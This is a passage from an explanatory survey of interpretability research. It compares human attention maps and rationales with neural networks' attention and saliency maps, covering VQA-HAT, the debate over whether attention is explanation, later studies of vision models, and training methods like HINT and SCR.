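| Lamp | 0.02 (4) | 0.03 (3) | 0.02 (4) |
| Wall | 0.01 (5) | 0.04 (2) | 0.01 (5) |

For network A the squared differences are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. For network B they sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. By this measure network B closely resembles the person, even though it puts nine-tenths of its weight on the sofa, and network A does not resemble her at all. The example is extreme, but the coefficient always counts the order of the unimportant cells as heavily as the order of the important ones.

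Blurred regions make this worse. The cells that a worker never touched all have the same weight, and Das and colleagues broke such ties by adding tiny random numbers to the human maps, averaging the results over three trials. If a worker sharpened 40 of the 196 cells, and a network ranked the same 40 highest and in the same order, her other 156 cells would still be in a random order relative to the network's. The expected coefficient would be 1 − (156³ − 156)/(196³ − 196), or about 0.50. A network can therefore match everything the worker marked and still score well below 1. The agreement between two people is a more realistic ceiling, because the same noise lowers it.

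### The results and the centre of the picture

Das and colleagues tested two networks. The Stacked Attention Network answered 58.9 per cent of questions correctly, and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network answered 62.1 per cent correctly. The second was then the top entry in a public competition, the VQA Challenge. It produces three maps for each question, one based on the single words, one on the phrases and one on the whole question.

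For comparison, Das and colleagues included random maps and maps from a saliency model, which receives no question and predicts where people will look when freely viewing a photograph for three seconds. They also collected three human maps for each validation question to see how well people agreed. The table gives the average correlation with the human maps, first for all the validation questions and then for a smaller set that corrects for a preference for the centre of the picture.

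| Source of the map | All questions | Human maps that favour the centre removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model without the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |
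| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The networks' maps matched people's maps better than chance, but much less closely than people's maps matched each other. The saliency model came much closer to that level of agreement, even though it had no access to the question.

Its success came largely from *centre bias*, the tendency of people's gaze to settle near the middle of a picture. The human maps in VQA-HAT also favour the middle, though less strongly. Das and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs and asked about prominent objects, which are often in the centre. They also made an artificial map that favoured the centre of the frame, whatever the picture or question. Its correlation was 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps. None of the attention maps matched the human maps as closely.

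Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the central blob, and repeated the comparison. The saliency model's score fell from 0.497 to −0.063, below all four attention maps, the best of which scored 0.114. This suggests that the attention maps reflect something about the question that the saliency model cannot. But the test puts the saliency model at a disadvantage, since a map that favours the centre will almost inevitably do badly on questions selected because people marked something else. The attention maps also lost more than half their modest agreement with people. It is hard to say how poor a score of 0.114 is without a figure for how well people agree with each other on this smaller set.

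Das and colleagues interpreted the same numbers differently in two versions of their paper, and the numbers support both interpretations. In the preprint, they called it "promising" that the trends for the attention maps held after the correction. In the conference version, they wrote that the correction "confirms our key finding" that the networks do not seem to look where people look.

Das and colleagues also noticed that the more accurate network had slightly more human-like maps. Two networks are thin evidence for a trend, and the more accurate network's word-based map scored a little lower than the other network's map. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* nevertheless repeats the observation as a general finding that the correlation rises as models become more accurate. Later researchers have compared many more models.

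Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) published a longer version in a journal under the same title. It keeps the main conclusion and adds an experiment in which training networks to match the human maps improved the networks' answers.

### Marking a picture for someone else

Although the paper's title asks where humans look, the experimenters gave the workers the answer and had them mark what another person would need to see to reach it. Das and colleagues call this "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". A worker could mark excellent evidence for an answer she had not worked out herself, so the human maps are closer to justifications than to records of how anyone found an answer.

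The first version of the task came closer to recording how workers searched the picture. They lightly sharpened large areas as they explored, and sometimes stopped too early. Das and colleagues preferred the second version because its maps helped other people answer correctly. That is a sensible standard for an explanation, but it selects maps for their usefulness to a reader, not for how accurately they show what the worker did.

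Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism in *Attention in Reasoning*. They argue that marks made afterwards on blurred pictures may not reflect the attention of people doing the task. In their own study, they tracked participants' eyes while the participants answered the questions, and recorded which answers were wrong.

The comparison in VQA-HAT is therefore between a map of the weights a network computed on the way to its answer and a map of the evidence a worker selected once she knew the answer. If the question is how many players are in a photograph, someone who has to count them will also check the empty parts of the field. A worker who already knows there are three may sharpen only those three players. A network that spread its weight over the whole field would then have a low correlation with her map, even though its weights might resemble the way people count.

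Das and colleagues could have tested the networks' maps more directly by sharpening each photograph where the network's weights were highest and asking the second group to answer from the result. This would have shown whether a machine's map can help a person answer the question, as the human maps did, regardless of how closely the two maps resemble each other. The conference paper reports no such test.

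### Different regions can support the same answer

Suppose the question is "Is it raining?" and the photograph shows open umbrellas and a wet road. A worker sharpens the part of the picture with the umbrellas, while a network gives weight only to the road. The two maps don't overlap, so their rank correlation is likely to be low. But someone who saw only the umbrellas would probably answer "yes", and so would someone who saw only the road. The low score reflects a choice between two reasonable grounds for the answer and does not mean that the network's map is useless.

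Either region would justify the answer about this picture, but in other pictures one may be better evidence than the other. People also put up umbrellas against the sun, and a road stays wet after the rain has stopped or a cleaning lorry has passed. A network that relies on the road will wrongly answer "yes" about a freshly washed street on a dry day. As in the loan example, only a faithful explanation would lead a user to expect that mistake, and here the faithful map differs from the worker's.

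Das and colleagues discuss necessary and sufficient maps. If a region is sufficient to answer a question, so is any larger region that contains it. For "What animal is present in the picture?", a map that covers the cat and half the room is sufficient, but so is a map of the whole photograph, which explains nothing. A map both necessary and sufficient would be the smallest region from which someone could answer. Das and colleagues consider this ill-defined as long as regions consist of pixels, because people will probably still recognise the cat after random pixels are blacked out. They leave open what larger, more meaningful units would make the idea workable.

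Objects are an obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues break each question into steps and list the objects that matter at each one. If any one of several objects is enough for a step, they score a map by the object it matches best. If the step requires several kinds of object, as a comparison does, they average the scores across those kinds. A network could then get full credit for looking at the wet road, as long as the list included it.

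However, using objects does not make the smallest sufficient region unique. In the rain example, the umbrellas and the road are each sufficient, so neither is necessary. For the same reason, a test that deletes one region at a time can miss both. Suppose that a network can use either clue and is 95 per cent confident of rain. If a tester covers only the umbrellas or only the road, the network's confidence stays at 95 per cent because the other clue is still visible. If she covers both, it drops to 40 per cent. By the measure of comprehensiveness described earlier, each region alone scores 0 and the two together score 0.55. The tester would have to cover regions in combination to discover that the network uses them at all.

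### Do attention weights show what produced the answer?

Comparing a network's attention map with people's also leaves open whether the map is faithful. The map shows where the weights were high, but the answer may not have depended on those regions. Researchers have debated this mainly for networks that process text, where attention gives weights to words instead of parts of a picture.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, then removing or altering the words with the highest weights should affect the prediction most, and moving the weight to other words should change it.

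Neither held reliably for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along as they go. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would alter the output. Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for online posts about hockey and baseball. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved that weight to "was", the output remained 0.01, which is strongly negative. The two attention maps would lead readers to attribute the same verdict to different words.

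They acknowledge that unimportant words may add noise to a rank correlation, as unimportant cells do in a picture. But gradients generally agreed much better than attention did with the effect of deleting words, and noise should have lowered that agreement too. They suggest that the network attaches each weight to an internal state that may already contain information from the rest of the text. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation for film reviews was about 0.65. Something similar could happen with pictures, since a network's description of one cell can include information about its surroundings.

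Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiment with altered weights proved less than it seemed to. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, one text at a time, and separately from the part of the network that computes them. This showed that other weights could have led to the same output, but not that a trained network would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

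In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the original network's weights to a simple model that considers each word separately, and used it to predict from hospital records whether a patient had diabetes. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.404 when all words had equal weight, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.753 with the original network's weights. They also trained a second network to imitate the original's outputs while weighting the words as differently as possible. With that network's weights, the simple model scored only 0.503. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

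Other results partly supported the critics. A whole network trained in this way could match the original's accuracy on film reviews with substantially different weights, so the alternatives did not depend on altering weights by hand. On two sets of news texts, the original network did almost as well when Wiegreffe and Pinter forced it to weight every word equally, with an F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them. If a network hardly needs its attention mechanism, the weights can't explain much about its decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the single faithful account.

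Jain and Wallace concede that some alternative weights may point to other good grounds for the same prediction, as the umbrellas and the road do. Attention would then give a sufficient but incomplete explanation, which they think would be acceptable for some uses and a problem for others.

Faithfulness is easier to check when the experimenter knows in advance which items matter. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built artificial datasets that meet this condition. The attention weights often reflected the importance of the items, but some models classified very accurately with weights that did not reflect it. Haab and colleagues call these failures silent because the model's accuracy does not reveal them. They recommend combining several separately trained models to reduce the risk of such failures.

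A network's low correlation with people can therefore mean that it used different but adequate evidence, that it used bad evidence, or that the map misrepresents what the network used. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey that mentions human attention data as a way to evaluate networks, warns that judging an explanation by how reasonable it seems cannot show whether the system or the explanation is faulty. High correlation is ambiguous too, because a map could highlight the umbrellas when the network based its answer on the road.

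## Later comparisons of human and machine grounds for an answer

Vision models have become far more accurate since Das and colleagues tested their two networks in 2016. Researchers have since tested whether more accurate models rely more on the grounds people would give, and whether people understand such models more easily. These tests cover many more models, and texts as well as pictures.

### Accuracy and resemblance in 84 networks

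The first large test covered 84 networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) took most of its human maps from ClickMe, an online game in which a player picks out the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object, and a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Players tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and mostly ignored the background.

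Fel and colleagues used the same gradient-based method on every network to compute saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. They calculated the rank correlation between each network's maps and the players' maps, and divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A network that matched the players as well as they matched one another would score 100 per cent.

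No network scored above 38 per cent for resemblance, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than the top scorer, resemblance fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate of the 84, ConvNext, named 85.8 per cent of the pictures correctly but scored only 22 per cent for resemblance. BagNet33, which named 63 per cent correctly, resembled people just as much. Centre bias was again a strong baseline: the average of all the ClickMe maps, which favours the middle whatever the picture shows, matched the individual maps better than half of the networks did.

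Gradient maps are often speckled, and a speckled map will correlate poorly with a smooth one even if both favour the same regions. If newer networks just had noisier gradients, the trend would be weak evidence about their grounds for an answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trade-off between accuracy and resemblance remained after the maps were shrunk by a factor of 16, which should average out much of the speckle.

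Two observers can agree on which region of an image matters and still use it differently, so Fel and colleagues ran a second experiment. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. The visible part ranged from 1 to 100 per cent of the pixels that players of a related game had marked as important. Fel and colleagues plotted how quickly people's accuracy rose as more of these pixels became visible, and did the same for the networks. More accurate networks again tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 had the most human-like curve. Because this experiment did not use gradients, its result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the explanation method.

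Fel and colleagues offered two explanations, which they considered equally likely but which have very different consequences for justification. Newer networks may have learned to use sound evidence that people overlook. Or they may have learned shortcuts, which are accidental regularities in ImageNet that match the right label there but would fail elsewhere.

Three years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put more weight on the networks' unusual cues. They examined hundreds of networks, 111 of which had reached human accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet. The closest match to the ClickMe maps came from a network with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on pictures altered slightly to mislead it. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human ones. Among more accurate networks, the resemblance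 dropped steeply. Similarly, networks predicted the recorded activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, and worse beyond that.

Linsley and colleagues say that the more accurate networks exploit background textures, statistics of the whole picture, and labels and watermarks on the photographs. They illustrate this with example maps but don't count how often it happens. Their statistical analysis didn't isolate a cause. Training methods and training data helped explain resemblance among the less accurate networks, but those associations disappeared among the more accurate ones.

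A watermark is a bad ground for naming an animal for the same reason that the snow behind the wolves is. Statistics of the whole picture are less clearly bad grounds, and Linsley and colleagues think that inscrutable strategies of this kind may be valuable for analysing medical images. The falling scores are therefore a reason to examine what accurate networks rely on, but they don't show that those grounds are unsound. Both teams could narrow the gap by training networks on human maps, so it isn't an inevitable result of accuracy.

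### The best match came from the least informative maps

The 84 networks differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what produced a human-like map. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, built four models that caption photographs, pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders, and gave them the same training data and settings. The encoder computes a description of each of 196 cells in the picture. The decoder writes the caption word by word and gives every cell an attention weight before each word. The encoder was either a convolutional network, which starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels, or a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the picture from the outset. The decoder was either an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, or a transformer.

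The human data came from 49 students, who looked at 200 photographs of people while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For each photograph, 27 of the students chose a person in the scene and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the scene as a whole. The models did both tasks too. The table gives the rank correlation between each source's maps and the viewers' gaze, as a percentage of the average correlation between two viewers. The last two columns correct for centre bias.

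| Source of the map | What a person attends to | Whole scene | What a person attends to, centre corrected | Whole scene, centre corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM decoder | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| Vision transformer, transformer decoder | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
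| Molmo | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| Average gaze on the other 199 pictures | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |

Molmo and Qwen3.5 are general-purpose models that Christian and colleagues did not train for these tasks. They have 7 and 9 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the four captioning models.

The scores of 47 to 89 per cent are not directly comparable with the 38 per cent of 2022, because the ceilings are different. Two viewers' gaze maps correlated at 0.27 on one task and 0.25 on the other, so 89 per cent of the ceiling is a raw correlation of at most 0.24. Das and colleagues found about the same correlation for their networks, but compared the maps with a much more consistent human standard. Simple maps that involve no model of the task did just as well on these two tasks. For describing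 a scene, the average gaze on other pictures matched human gaze better than all four captioning models and as well as Molmo. For saying what a person attends to, the outlines of the people matched it best.

The choice of decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance in resemblance, while the choice of encoder explained 9 per cent. Christian and colleagues point out that the transformer decoders were also larger and deeper, so the type of decoder may not be the only cause of the difference.

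The most human-like maps of the four models were also almost uniform. Christian and colleagues measured how widely each map spread its weight with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log 196

where p is the share of the weight on each cell. H is 1 when every cell has the same weight and 0 when one cell has it all, and 196 to the power H gives the number of cells that the map effectively covers. For the viewers, H was 0.55 on one task and 0.62 on the other, which corresponds to about 18 and 26 cells. The transformer decoders covered between 91 and 148 cells. The LSTM decoders, which had the best scores, had an H of 0.999 and covered about 195.

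A rank correlation allows this because it ignores how concentrated the weights are. The LSTM models also scored higher on five other measures, so ranking alone doesn't explain their lead. Christian and colleagues suggest that people glance around a new scene before settling on something, and that a diffuse map scores well because it covers those glances. Blurring the maps raised every model's score, which fits this suggestion. But a user who wanted to know why a model wrote a caption would learn very little from a map that weights everything almost equally.

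The LSTM maps also changed least with the task. The correlation between a model's maps for the two tasks was 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models and only 0.34 and 0.35 for the transformer models, against 0.66 for the viewers' average maps. The LSTM models were therefore closer to the human figure, while the transformers' maps changed more with the task than the viewers' did. Still, a map that stays much the same whether the model is describing a street or saying what a pedestrian is looking at can't explain much about either answer.

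Like other transformers, Molmo computes many attention maps, and its 94 per cent is the score for only one of 784. Christian and colleagues chose the map that best matched where the viewers looked. They checked the choice on pictures they had not used to make it, so the score is not just a result of picking the best of many maps. It shows that Molmo contains a map that resembles human gaze, but the comparison doesn't test faithfulness, which here means whether Molmo's captions depend on that map.

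### Asking a model where people would look

Researchers can also ask a model for a map directly. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten students who viewed 33 photographs of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. They gave the same photographs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for 20 to 25 points, each with a weight. Smoothed into maps, the points had an average correlation of 0.52 with the students' gaze. The correlation was 0.57 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Gemini Flash and 0.43 for Claude.

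These figures measure how well the models forecast where people look, unlike those in the studies above. The prompt told the model to act as an expert on visual attention and predict where many observers would look, and it didn't mention any answer or decision that the model had reached. Similarly, a colleague who knew the underwriter well could predict that he would cite unstable income, but we would learn nothing from this about how the colleague decides on loans. The prompt also told the model to give high weights to faces, vehicles, hazards and text, and to favour the centre slightly, so some of the agreement may have come from Wang and Vallejo's instructions. They compared the models with chance but not with a plain central blob, which had done well in earlier studies.

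Current models can predict, to some extent, how people's gaze changes with their purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find a particular object or to remember the scene. Ten people had viewed each scene for each purpose. In the scenes that didn't contain the object, Qwen3-VL's search points had an average correlation of 0.45 with the gaze of people who were searching, and 0.19 with the gaze of people who were memorising. Since the object was absent, the model must have used information about where such objects usually are. Its written reasoning about a missing bottle listed near the table and behind the dishes as places to look.

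Zhang also made maps from the attention weights inside the models. These showed the same sensitivity to purpose, but they matched people's gaze less well than the points the models gave in their answers. A map produced on request is therefore better for convincing people. But a developer looking for errors has no reason to prefer it, because a model that can predict what people find important can produce a plausible map even when it based its answer on a watermark.

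### Does resemblance make a model easier to understand?

The comparisons so far measure resemblance but do not establish whether it is useful. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand what vision models respond to, then examined which properties of a model are associated with better understanding. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

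Colin and colleagues tested features inside the models. The individual numbers that a network computes often respond to several unrelated things, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those numbers as several thousand features, only a few of which are active at any place in a picture. One feature might respond to a stingray's bulging eyes. For each model, they tested the three features that contributed most to its classification of each of 559 photographs. For each feature, participants saw an artificial picture that activates it strongly, nine photographs that also activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in them.

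Earlier studies used a multiple-choice test, in which people saw example pictures and decided which of two new pictures also activated the feature. Colin and colleagues showed that people could pass it by elimination. When the researchers replaced the useful examples with uninformative ones, people were right 60 per cent of the time for one model and 54 per cent for another, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The new test has no alternatives to eliminate.

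To test whether people understood *where* a feature is active, Colin and colleagues gave them a new photograph and asked them to click on the place. Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels at which the feature is less active than at the clicked pixel, and m the share at which it is less active than average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

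A click on a pixel of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If 70 per cent of the pixels have below-average activity and someone clicks on a pixel more active than 94 per cent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. Random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, where m is the share of pixels with below-average activity. That is 0.40 in this example, so the scale slightly understates performance on features that are active in only a small part of the picture.

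To test whether participants understood *what* a feature represents, the experimenters asked them to describe it briefly. A separate model then scored how well the description fitted the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Another program measured how similar participants' descriptions of the same feature were. Participants also rated their confidence.

| Model | How it learned | Where (0.50 = chance) | Description fits (0.19 = chance) | Descriptions agree | Confidence (1 to 5) |
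|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many uses. All four were harder to understand than ViT-B, an older design of about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to understanding, which is a problem for any test of explanations that only asks people whether they feel they understand.

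Colin and colleagues then compared these scores with three forms of resemblance to people. The first, which Fel and colleagues had also measured, is overlap between the regions a model uses and the regions people mark. It had almost no relation to how well people could locate the features (a rank correlation of 0.14). The second, fine-grained resemblance, is agreement with people about small visual differences, such as how alike two species of butterfly are. It had no consistent relation either, with correlations of −0.41 and 0.20 on two datasets. The third, coarse resemblance, is agreement about broad categories, for instance that of a buffalo, a spider and grass, the two animals belong together. It correlated with better understanding of both where and what, at 0.84 and 0.85 on one dataset. On another dataset the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60, which were not statistically significant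 with so few models.

The closest association was with locality, the degree to which a feature is active in a small part of the picture, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the scores for locating features. A feature that responds to one spot gives people something definite to point at or name. The scoring rule did not create this result, since high scores are, if anything, slightly harder to get for such features.

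These are correlations across six models. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives them little statistical power, and that locality and coarse resemblance may occur together, in which case either could explain the correlations. They also report 27 such correlations from the same six models, and one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Performance on standard tasks had no significant relation to understanding, and Colin and colleagues call the two orthogonal. But some of the correlations were strongly negative, including −0.77 between skill at dividing pictures into objects and how well people's descriptions fitted, and six models are too few to rule out that more capable models are harder to understand.

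With those reservations, the experiment is evidence against judging a model by whether its maps cover the regions people choose. A model can respond to a dog's face, as a person would, but compute something from it that people have no name for. Sharing people's broad categories seems to help more than matching those regions. The finding applies most directly to prediction, because locating a feature in a new picture means predicting part of the model's behaviour. Colin and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the model's final answers, spot its mistakes or judge whether its grounds were good.

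### Human and machine highlights in text

For text, researchers can run the comparison in the other direction and put human explanations through the tests designed for machines. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this with six datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support an answer. They tested four kinds of model, from simple word-counting methods to RoBERTa, then a standard language model. Their sufficiency score is

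sufficiency = 1 − max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on the marked words)

so it is 1 when the marked words alone leave the model at least as confident as before.

Human rationales often scored poorly, sometimes because the annotator made a mistake. In one example, the claim to check is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the text says that it is a Puff Daddy album released in July 1997. The annotator's selection left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In other cases, the model caused the low score. In one pair of sentences, one says that a man sits on a couch and the other has him "laying down" on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is a good reason to judge the sentences contradictory, but the sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model had not learned to treat the two words as incompatible.

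In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least one of the simpler models, although RoBERTa was more accurate. This is similar to the falling resemblance in pictures, but the comprehensiveness results showed the opposite pattern, with deletion of the human-marked words reducing RoBERTa's confidence more than that of the simplest models. RoBERTa apparently needed both the words people marked and the rest of the text.

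The scores also depend on what a model does with no text at all. For a harmless comment on Wikipedia, "makes sense. have a good one", the annotators had marked nothing, since it contained no personal attack. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model's default answer was "no attack". Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far a rationale improves on an empty one:

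corrected sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of no text) / (1 − sufficiency of no text)

Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident in its answer with the full text, 91 per cent with only the marked words and 90 per cent with no text. The plain score is 91/95, or about 0.96, which looks excellent. The corrected score adjusts for the score with no text, which is 90/95, or about 0.95. It is (0.96 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 0.2.

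A human rationale can fail to account fully for a model's confidence and still be good evidence for the right answer. On questions about short passages, human rationales had an average sufficiency of 0.85 for RoBERTa, so the model was somewhat less confident when it received only the sentences people had marked. It was more accurate, however, with those sentences than with the full passages. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard for explanations of models.

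Language models can now produce highlights themselves. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four fairly small models to classify a text and then list the words that supported the answer. They compared these lists with people's highlights and with the results of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through the network to assign part of the output to each word.

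They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each mark six words of a 20-word review and share four of them, they treat 16 of the 20 words alike, an agreement of 0.80. Random marking would give 0.58, so κ is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

On English film reviews, three of the models' own word lists had agreement scores of 0.53 to 0.60 with the human highlights, and the fourth model's scored 0.32 to 0.35. The words chosen by relevance propagation agreed with the human highlights only slightly or not at all. Despite this large difference in resemblance, the lists, the relevance scores and the human highlights all proved about equally faithful when Brandl and Eberle hid the selected words and measured how far the model's confidence fell.

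When no number was specified, the models listed about 80 per cent of the words in a film review, while people had marked about 30 per cent. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models how many words to choose, so part of the resemblance is due to that instruction. The relevance method often gave its highest scores to words in the instructions instead of the review. This may be a faithful account of what affected the output, but it complicates the comparison with people, who could not mark those words.

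Agreement was lower on a harder task, finding signs of forced labour in news articles, where κ ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the sign it had to look for. In a film review, almost any reader, human or machine, can tell the verdict from a few words such as "dull" or "moving". A long article has many more passages to choose from, so low agreement may only reflect a choice between equally good grounds, as in the example of the umbrellas and the wet road.

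## Training models to use the grounds that people give

A network whose grounds differ from people's need not stay that way, because researchers can retrain it. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal values to reduce its *loss*, a number that rises with the errors in its answers. A designer who wants the network to use human grounds can add a second term:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × difference between the model's grounds and people's

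The number λ sets the balance between matching the human maps and answering correctly. At zero, training is the same as before, and at very high values the network will match the maps but give worse answers.

In the loan example, training the model on the grounds people give could produce one that actually refuses applicants because of unstable income. Several such methods have raised accuracy, including the training on human attention maps that Das and colleagues reported in 2017. But accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the human maps.

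### How the penalties work

Two methods from 2019, HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) and self-critical reasoning (SCR), apply the idea to questions about photographs. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, describe both in terms of how sensitive an answer is to each region of the picture:

S(a, r) = sum of the gradients of P(a) with respect to the numbers that describe region r

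Here P(a) is the probability that the network gives to answer a. HINT ranks the regions by their sensitivity for the correct answer and compares this ranking with a human attention map from VQA-HAT. If the person ranked region i above region j, a penalty of this kind can take the form

max(0, S(correct, j) − S(correct, i))

Suppose the question is what colour the cat is, and the sensitivities are 0.5 for the sofa, 0.2 for the cat and 0.1 for the wall. A person would rank the cat first, so only the sofa and the cat are in the wrong order, and the penalty is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Training reduces this penalty by making the answer depend more on the cat or less on the sofa.

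SCR doesn't need a full ranking, only a division of the regions into influential ones and the rest. It has two penalties:

max(0, S(correct, other region) − S(correct, influential region))

max(0, S(wrong, top region) − S(correct, top region))

The top region is the one that most influences the correct answer. The second penalty applies when that region supports a wrong answer more than the correct one, as when the cat's fur pushes the network more towards "brown" than towards "grey".

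The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues developed for the networks that sort photographs into categories, compares whole maps. Let g be the network's saliency map and h the human map. The loss is

classification error + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺ ‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

P₁ leaves a map as it is, and each later Pᵢ blurs and shrinks it further, so the two maps have to agree in outline as well as in detail. The function z subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall strength. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term is a common penalty on large internal values θ. Fel and colleagues had human maps for only some of the training photographs and left out the map penalty for the others.

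### What happened with random maps

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether HINT and SCR work because of the human maps. In their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, the most common answers differ between the training and test sets. If "white" is the most common answer to a type of colour question in the training set, another colour will be more common in the test set. A network that relies on the common training answers instead of the picture will therefore do badly.

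They fine-tuned a standard network called UpDn with each method, first using the human cues and then using inverted cues, which marked as important whatever people had considered unimportant. They also tried random cues, either fixed or redrawn on each pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

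| Training | VQA-CPv2, training questions | VQA-CPv2, test questions | VQAv2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random maps | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
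| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, HINT gained about 8 points whether it learned from human maps, the opposites of those maps or random maps. The small differences between the versions were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human maps and HINT with random maps were either both right or both wrong on about 91 per cent of the questions.

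Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularization*, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The original network had learned which answers usually go with which questions, and relying on this lowers its score on VQA-CPv2. Anything that weakens this reliance will raise the test score, even if the network uses the wrong part of the picture. Accuracy fell on the training questions and on VQAv2, where relying on the usual answers helps, and both drops fit this account. A network that had learned to use the picture should have done well on both datasets.

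The last row of the table tests the account directly. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the map penalty with one that needs no maps:

loss = error(P, correct answers) + error(P, all zeros)

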